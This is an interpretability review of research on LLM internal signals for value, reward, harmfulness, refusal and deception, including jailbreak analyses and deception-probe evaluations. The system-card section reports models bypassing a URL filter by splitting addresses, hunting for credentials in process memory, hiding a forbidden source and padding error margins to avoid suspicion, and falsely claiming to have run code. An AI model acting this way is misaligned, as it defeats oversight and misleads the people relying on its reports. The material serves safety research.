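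Shorter code isn't necessarily better, as one pair of programs shows. Both are meant to calculate when the last of several ants will walk off a plank. If the plank has length 4, with one ant at position 1 walking left and another at position 3 walking right, both ants fall off after one second. The shorter program, which has the preferred word and no comments, wrongly returns 3. The program with a control word has comments explaining the reasoning and correctly returns 1. A single pair can't show that preferred words lower accuracy in general.

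In two further experiments, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on school mathematics problems and, separately, on multiple-choice science questions. Scores rose for answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not for answers to a different set of mathematics problems. Scores that track a model's chance of success should rise when it improves at a kind of question, but the training also made answers in that format more familiar, which might be enough to raise the scores.

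The other experiment used a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another group had trained to write type hints during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The training also taught it that a fictional company called Wood Labs evaluates AI models. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for Nemotron, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on held-out criteria. They then gave the model the same kind of coding questions, with prompts that mentioned either Wood Labs or deployment. Before the training, the two sets of prompts scored nearly the same on the axis. After it, the Wood Labs prompts scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher.

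The researchers suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that the type hint in evaluation prompts may give it a clearer criterion for success. The value rose before the model had written anything, so the quality of its work can't explain the difference.

### High value as evidence of good work

A monitor that treated a high score on the value axis as a sign of good work would be wrong in several of these cases. It would rate a program more highly for containing a favourite word, and its rating would change more in response to renamed variables than to bugs. The score also depends on how clear the request is. Jiang and colleagues scored about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, at the last token before the reply. A third of the prompts in the highest-scoring quarter asked the model to extract information from a text, compared with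 almost none in the lowest quarter. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. The original pretrained model didn't show this pattern on the same axis, so later training seems to have produced it.

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) reports a direction in Qwen2.5-14B that tracked whether the model supported or opposed statements about contested values. It almost perfectly matched the direction for whether simple statements about alphabetical order were true. Steering the model towards a wrong answer often changed its reasoning to fit. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". This direction isn't the value axis, but the experiment gives another reason for caution because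 it shows that pushing an internal evaluation can produce a plausible argument along with the wrong verdict.

The result also depends on how researchers build the axis. Jiang and colleagues made a second axis from the same conversations by contrasting the whole paragraph after the discovery with the paragraph in which the discovery took place. After preference training, the favourite word rose on this second axis in both the user's prompt and the model's reply, but it rose on the value axis only in the reply. Steering a word in the prompt up the second axis made the untrained model choose it 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%. Steering along the value axis had no such effect. The researchers conclude that the second axis encodes how good something is, while the value axis concerns the model's own progress. But both methods are reasonable ways to look for value, and they gave directions with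 different effects. Most of the evidence comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers didn't test whether larger models track value in the same way.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether activations predict the real outcomes of coding agents, models that carry out a task by running commands and reading the results. They gave three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, with at most ten turns each. They saved the last-layer activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the whole attempt, and trained a linear probe on the averages to predict success. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. A stronger baseline, based on how token probabilities changed during the attempt,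 beat the probe in only one of the nine combinations.

This probe predicts actual success, but it doesn't yet test value partway through a task, because the average includes every action up to the end. By then, the agents had also seen error messages and other feedback. A classifier using those messages might predict many of the same failures.

### Neurons for value and for surprise

A value estimate should change as a task unfolds. In reinforcement learning, the difference between one estimate and the next is the temporal-difference error, or prediction error:

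prediction error = new value − previous value

If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when it finds a key step, the error is +0.5. If a mistake then lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the error is −0.6. The full formula also multiplies the new value by a discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine neurons in animals signal errors of this kind.

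Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both quantities in language models. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the hidden state. To find value neurons, they trained a small non-linear probe to make each estimate match the next, and the last estimate match the actual reward. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights, and the probe predicted success about as well as before even with less than 1% of its inputs left.

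The probe's predictions before the answer were only modestly accurate. Its AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length did better than the probe on both benchmarks. At this stage, the value neurons may mostly reflect how difficult the question is. In a separate analysis at the end of the response, the AUROC stayed mostly above 0.8.

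Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's performance depends on these neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was between 73.4% and 77.0%. In layer 2, the effect of zeroing the top neurons also differed between tasks.

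| Benchmark | What it tests | Normal accuracy | Value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that these neurons are specifically related to reward, but the results fit other explanations. A math solution usually takes many more tokens than the name of a person or place, so a small disruption at every token has more chances to cause an error. A neuron could also predict success because the model needs it for reasoning, without representing the chance of success. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Turning the neurons up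 and down, and checking whether the model persists or changes course, would test more directly whether they represent value.

To study prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and restarted the model several times at each boundary to estimate the value there. They trained a second probe to predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next, and again a small share of the neurons was enough. They call these dopamine neurons. In one example, a single neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical error. However, they trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so these results don't show how well it handles the many paragraphs that make little difference.

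The probe was nonetheless useful for choosing what to write next. At each paragraph boundary, the model produced four candidates and kept the one with the highest predicted change. With this method, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when choosing among the four at random and 67.3% when judging their own candidates. Unlike the zeroing experiment, this one shows that the signal contains information about which steps help.

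### A functional welfare axis

Researchers can also use reward to find a direction. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze of emoji tiles, some of which gave a reward and others a penalty. They chose emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, so that the direction would not just reflect existing associations with words like "treasure" or "poison". They then computed one vector from the activations for rewarded moves and another from those for penalized moves.

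The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The subtraction could have created some of this opposition, because each vector is the difference between one kind of move and a pool that includes the other kind. In a discussion of *How's it going?*, Han reports that the opposition remained when each kind of move was compared only with moves onto neutral tiles.

Outside the maze, steering with the penalty vector produced negative statements about the model's own state, excessive backtracking, uncertainty and refusals of harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Swapping the reward and penalty emoji gave the same results, so the particular emoji don't explain them.

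The vectors also worked in models never trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in models that had only been pretrained to predict text. Han and colleagues therefore argue that reinforcement learning uses a direction that was already there, which they call a functional welfare axis. "Welfare" here means how well things are going for the system's goals, and "functional" means that they are describing only behaviour and make no claim about whether a model experiences anything.

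The evidence linking this axis to correctness is stronger than the evidence the AIME test provided for the value axis. The axis separated right answers from wrong ones on mathematics and MMLU, even among answers with similar confidence. Its effects on backtracking and stated confidence resemble those of the value axis, and Jiang and colleagues describe the two as related. However, similar effects don't establish that they are the same direction.

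A replication suggests that the opposition between the vectors depends on learning the maze. In *functional-wellbeing*, the Hugging Face user davidafrica measured the cosine similarity between the reward and penalty vectors in the later layers (−1 means exactly opposite). The similarity was −0.54 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and −0.86 for a 14-billion-parameter one, but +0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model had not mastered the maze, so it's unclear from this run whether it lacks a reward–penalty axis or just never learned to use one for the task.

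The essay *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* points out that the axis combines a record of whether the model is succeeding with the model's reaction to failure, such as refusing harmless requests. Training a model to have the same activations when it fails as when it succeeds might remove this reaction, but could also damage the model's ability to detect that it is failing.

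## Do models represent harm in requests and in their own actions?

A model can make good progress on a task it should refuse, so signals of success can't show whether the task is harmful. Researchers have looked for signals of harm mainly in requests, which are easy to collect and label. There is less evidence about signals of harm in a model's own actions, and much of it comes from Anthropic's examinations of its Claude models.

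### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a refusal direction in 2024 by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction might represent harm or only the decision to refuse. Comparing average activations can't distinguish the two, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones.

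Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at two tokens. One is the last token of the request. The other is the last of the few tokens that chat software adds after each request to mark the start of the model's turn. Both can draw on the whole request, but Zhao and colleagues suspected that they held different information, because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the added tokens.

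The informative cases were the model's mistakes, namely harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at the end of the request, and close to refused requests at the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect its harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt the response the model is about to give. This leads to two directions:

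harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests, at the last token of the request

refusal direction = the same difference, at the last token of the whole prompt

Steering models along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests. To tell the two effects apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

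Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction makes it refuse ordinary requests, but here it changes the answer to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the direction does more than make refusal words likely. The unchanged "No" under the push towards refusal is harder to interpret. The model would say "No" if it still judged the request harmless, but the push might also make that word more likely. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues said the refusal direction acts shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

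They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests changed the harmfulness signal little, so they propose using it to screen requests.

### What happens when a model complies with a harmful request

A model may comply with a harmful request because it doesn't represent the harm, or it may represent the harm and comply anyway. Chua and colleagues looked for both cases in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They built the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, then measured them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In Llama, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. The table shows the results at layer 27 for jailbreaks that succeeded.

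| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Harmful request with a persona for the model | Active | Suppressed |
| Harmful request in different wording | Suppressed | Active |
| Harmful request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the persona attack fits the simple account that the model represents harm but doesn't refuse. With the reworded requests, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. So an active refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal, although researchers can force a refusal by adding enough of that direction.

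Chua and colleagues then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and built another harmfulness direction by subtracting the average for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones. Replies to the persona and reworded prompts now scored like other harmful replies, and replies to the code prompts scored between harmful and harmless ones. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful.

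The measurement supports only the narrower claim that this direction separates harmful text from harmless text. The model might produce similar activations when reading harmful text written by someone else, so the activations could reflect what the reply is about rather than an evaluation of the model's own conduct. Chua and colleagues also measured each group of replies at the token where its signal peaked, so the signal at a typical token may be weaker.

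Their training method, HARC, tries to make both signals active whenever a request is harmful. It adds this penalty for each harmful request:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the level each should reach. If m were 0.5 and a persona prompt gave similarities of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4. For harmless requests, the penalty applies whenever either similarity rises above zero. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones.

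The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals. The first column of results is an average over four kinds of attack. The second is from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the third is an average over five tests of general ability.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
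| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC made the models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from a part that fine-tuning lacked, which preserves predictions on harmless requests. The penalty raises the two signals separately, so the result doesn't show that the harmfulness signal now triggers refusal.

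The attack using code is a useful check because neither direction was active on those prompts, so HARC had little to amplify. With HARC, the attack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on the small Llama model, but from 68.8% to 24.2% on the 70-billion-parameter version. Someone with access to the model's weights needed only about 160 harmful training examples to undo HARC.

### Long conversations and other languages

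A harmful aim can emerge over several messages that each look harmless. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) measured harmfulness directions in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using conversations from three automated attack methods. They gave the models each full conversation, its latest message alone, and the whole conversation put into one message. They also tried putting harmless filler before the harmful request to check whether length alone explained the results.

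Harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones as they went on, especially in the middle and late layers. Separation was best with the full conversation and generally worse when the history was missing or condensed into one message, so the signal depends on the accumulated context and not just on the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that separation may also improve because later messages state the harmful aim more openly.

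The harmfulness directions separated cases more reliably than the refusal-related direction, and the two kinds of direction were only weakly similar. But the refusal-related direction was a stand-in, built by subtracting failed attacks from successful ones. Those conversations all had a harmful aim, so they probably differ less from one another than harmful conversations differ from harmless ones. We would therefore expect weaker separation even if the model represented refusal clearly. The experiment also involved no steering, so we can't tell from it what caused the models to comply.

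Kompella and Mahajan (2026) ran interventions in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a study of why models refuse less reliably in some languages. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They translated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into six languages and computed a harmfulness direction for each language. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the English direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others, so weaker detection of harm in the Indian languages may still contribute to the gap in refusals.

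Kompella and Mahajan studied refusal by subtracting the model's average activation when it complied from its average when it refused, both measured at the point where it gave its verdict. The difference was small in the early layers and grew steadily towards the output. Its absolute cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction was at most 0.10 in any layer when they pooled the languages, and at most 0.15 for any single language.

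Two directions can be at right angles and still be connected, because later layers can turn one signal into another. Steering showed such a connection between harmfulness and refusal. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful prompts that the model had complied with and added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 as the model generated each token. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. It refused only 4% of harmless prompts. Adding the direction in a single pass made refusal words more likely at layer 10, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. Steering along the refusal direction itself worked in at most one of five cases, but five cases are too few to conclude much.

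The model may process the languages differently after it detects harm. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the many specialised subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language, but at the last layer it shared at most two. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why the same harm signal leads to refusal in one language but not in another. Their check on a second model didn't cover the steering results, which so far apply only to Sarvam.

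### Features active during prohibited actions

Both directions for requests come from large sets of labelled prompts. Harmful actions that a model takes while working are rarer and more varied, so Anthropic searched for them more broadly. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the search and several of the cases it found. Most of the behaviour came from earlier versions of the model.

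The main tool was a sparse autoencoder. Like the second network that Tiwari and colleagues used, it splits activations into simpler features, each with its own direction. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts on which it activates most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. To find features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, Anthropic compared pairs of texts with and without the concept. It then flagged training transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning of those that remained.

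A flag is weak evidence by itself. If someone monitored 100 features that varied independently, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would be in the top 1% for at least one. How to interpret a flag depends mostly on what the model was doing when the feature activated.

In one transcript, a model had to delete some files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without its deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. Anthropic accepts that the result was a valid solution, but worries that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong.

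### From an active feature to a judgement of wrongdoing

The label "guilt and shame" summarises the texts that activate the feature most. The feature might respond to something broader, such as awkward workarounds or apologies, with guilt as only the most obvious example. Even if the label is right, the model could represent guilt without applying it to itself. For example, it might be predicting that the user will object, or representing the fact that people often disapprove of such shortcuts. Removing fiction and passages the model was only reading doesn't rule out these possibilities.

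A direct test would repeat the task with explicit permission to empty the files. If the feature stayed just as active, it would be responding to the emptying rather than to the rule against it. Anthropic does not describe making this comparison for this case or steering the guilt feature.

In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a setting that would have made a script skip permission checks. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy activated. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, and its output presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

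In the second case, the model had instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing its source, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

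This case is stronger evidence than the emptied files because the features changed when the situation did. The model also wrote about how to avoid suspicion in its reasoning, which is independent evidence of concealment. But the activations may partly reflect the words it had already written there.

### Causal evidence and the "dual role" of transgression features

If a feature represents an objection to an action, strengthening it should make the model less likely to act. Anthropic tested this on a transcript in which the model lacked the credentials to submit a signed code change. When the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched for them in the file system and a running program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

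Steering this feature in either direction reduced the searching. With the feature weakened, the model pursued the task by ordinary means and didn't consider searching the program's memory. Strengthening it often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and only a larger one led to refusal.

Anthropic calls this a dual role and attributes it to the feature representing both the content of a transgression and a negative attitude towards it. On this account, weak steering makes the model represent the action, and stronger steering activates enough of the negative attitude to stop the model from taking it. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. However, these similarities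 are small, with cosines of only 0.13 for the top three.

The experiment shows that a feature active during a prohibited action can influence whether the model goes ahead, but it is less clear that the feature represents a judgement about the model's own conduct. Anthropic added the direction at every token, including those of the user's request, so the model may have refused because the request now seemed dangerous. Zhao and colleagues got refusals this way by steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction. Adding the direction only at the tokens of the planned action would test this explanation more directly.

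Another experiment shows that an internal state can make an action less likely without being a judgement about it. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked to delete, and had the model continue them many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made them less common. The model also deliberated more when destructive actions became rarer and less when they became more common. In transcripts without steering, positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think.

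Frustration made the model less likely to delete a file, even though frustration isn't a belief that the deletion is wrong. So if guilt had the same effect, the guilt feature might represent an objection to the action, or it might, like frustration, just make the model reason more before acting.

### Findings from later models

Later work relied more on verbal descriptions of activations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that compared these descriptions with the model's stated reasoning. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet, and a filter had rejected a web address. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into pieces the filter wouldn't recognise. The description of its activations included the phrase "string concatenation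 trick to bypass URL filter".

That description is more specific than a guilt label and concerns the model's own action. But the split address was visible in the command, so the description may only reflect what the code does. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details. It says they indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

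False claims about the model's own work are a better test, because the sentence itself can look normal. In one case from Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an early version wrote two strategies for a computer game and claimed that one had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". A reader of the whole conversation could also have worked this out, but the descriptions show that the activations linked the claim to the missing test while the model was making it.

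In some cases from the same investigation, the model took a consequential step that nobody had requested while its activations represented the user as having approved it. So the absence of a wrongdoing signal doesn't prove that an action was permitted. These examples can't show how common such states are, because the investigator examined transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

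For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic graded the link between a state and an action. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a score of 2 to 5 out of 10 covers weak evidence and states unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires the descriptions to connect the state to a particular choice. A guilt feature that activates while the model empties the files anyway would probably score below 6. Even a high score would be based on another model's reading of the descriptions, not on an intervention.

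## Does a probe keep its meaning on new text and false answers?

A probe used as a detector will be applied to text unlike its training data, including answers that contradict what the model has been told or has learned. It will still produce a score, but the score may no longer measure the intended property. A correctness probe, for example, can instead measure how difficult the question is, how familiar the wording is, or whether the answer is the one the model is supposed to give.

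### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording changes. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences and three question sets, joining each question to one of its possible answers. They then made changes that don't affect whether a statement is true: they added typos or stray punctuation, translated the statements into French or Spanish, or changed the word order to match that of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also tested negation, which reverses whether a statement is true, and switched the labels accordingly.

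To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to a model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A text's perplexity is higher when the model gives its tokens lower probabilities. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how rare a statement's word sequences were in those data.

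Each altered set had its own probe, trained on that set and tested on other statements altered in the same way. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can still learn to read truth from the activations, not whether an existing probe still works. On Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, every method reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, more steeply for the model's own true-or-false judgement (a slope of −0.64) than for a linear probe (−0.43) or a small neural network (−0.46) trained on the activations.

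These slopes are best used to compare how steeply the methods decline. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but one of their other slopes is −1.76, and a slope with both variables standardised can't go below −1. The decline also varied widely between models. For the small neural network, the slope was −1.53 with Llama 3.1 70B and only −0.07 with Gemma 3 4B.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to the wording of their training data. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge doesn't explain it. But some of the changes may have removed information, since a typo can make it unclear which city a sentence is about. A translated sentence tests the model's knowledge of French as well as geography. Translation lowered AUROC sharply while barely raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity,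 at least as measured by perplexity, can't fully explain the decline. It is safer to conclude that a statement's truth becomes harder to read from its last token when the statement's form changes.

By contrast, when Haller and colleagues trained the small neural network on negated sentences, it did about as well on negated sentences as on the originals. But *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an earlier test of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated sentences. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

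So the activations contained the information, but the original probes had learned to detect something else. They may have detected whether the things named in a sentence are associated with each other. Paris and France are, which is a good sign that "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but the same association is misleading for "Paris is not the capital of France". Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained no negations, so nothing in the training data separated association from truth.

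### Probes for deliberate deception

A false statement can be a mistake or a lie, and a probe for truth doesn't distinguish them. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe for deception that became the starting point for much later work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then insert the same fact, such as a sentence about the size of the blue whale, as the model's reply under both instructions. They save the activations for all but the last five tokens of the reply and train a logistic regression on them to predict which instruction the model received.

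The reply is identical under both instructions, so the probe can't tell them apart by detecting a false sentence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues meant it to detect the intention to deceive. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the probe transferred well to scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

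Later tests gave weaker results. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the original experiment and found that the released code set the detection threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole answer by its average score. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

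Natarajan and colleagues used the original pair of instructions with Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984 on a set of straightforward lies to 0.374 on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On the MASK facts, honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. They also found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

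The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token to find out what determines a probe's performance. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the facts for 2.5%. Using the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose those pairs using results on the same datasets. A single pair chosen beforehand reached only 0.721. Knowing what kind of lie to expect did help in a separate test with 16 known types of deception, where probes built for the right type beat the original in 12 cases.

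Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore did separate honest answers from deceptive ones, although these probes may rely on peculiarities of each dataset. The original probe had learned a distinction that matched the one between honest and deceptive answers in some situations and reversed it in others.

Cooney and colleagues tried the probe on models that they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. Some of these models treated every user as female but denied having any information about the user's gender. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, where chance is 0.5. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure came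 from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. Changes to the model during training can't be the only cause, because the probe also did poorly when the researchers just told the untrained model to keep the user's gender secret.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu shows how a probe that scores perfectly on honest answers can rank dishonest ones almost exactly backwards. In his game, the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

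| User | True bit | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with one of two letters, and each prompt sets what the letters mean. L might stand for 0 and K for 1 in one trial, and the reverse in another, so a probe can't do well by recognising a particular letter.

On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are the same. Training one probe to predict the bit and another to predict the answer on these trials produces the same probe twice, because the activations and labels are identical. More ally trials wouldn't help, because the two labels would match on those too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

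The two labels are opposites on rival trials, so the positive cases for one are the negative cases for the other (ties count as half for both):

AUROC for the bit = share of pairs in which a trial with bit 1 scores higher than one with bit 0

AUROC for the answer = share of pairs in which a trial with bit 0 scores higher than one with bit 1

Every pair that counts towards one therefore counts against the other:

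AUROC for the answer = 1 − AUROC for the bit

Suppose the probe scores two rival trials with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 at 0.3 and 0.7. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for the bit is 0.25. The required answer is the opposite of the bit in these trials, so the AUROC for the answer is 0.75. The probe therefore detects the required answer fairly well but the truth poorly.

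Jayabahu trained several models on the game with reinforcement learning, then fitted probes at the last token of the prompt. One probe was trained only on ally trials and the other on both ally and rival trials. The label was always the true bit. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, at the last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
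|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three training runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The second probe ranked every pair of rival trials correctly from the same activations, so the first probe's AUROC of 0.006 does not by itself show that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. By the formula above, the first probe also had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer.

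The second probe has to fit the bit for allies as well as rivals, so it isn't just the first with its sign reversed. It was also trained on about twice as many examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth. The comparison therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

The last two rows show that the overlap in labels doesn't always make a probe fail. These models learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. A probe that detected only the model's upcoming answer would have scored about 0.5, since that answer never varied. The ally-fitted probes scored well above that, so they at least partly tracked the true bit. The result also depends on depth. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers and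 reversed the ranking only in the later ones.

Negated sentences cause a similar problem. According to Jayabahu, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a truth direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with a component that depends on negation. Adding negated sentences to the training data separated the two.

### Frozen and refitted probes

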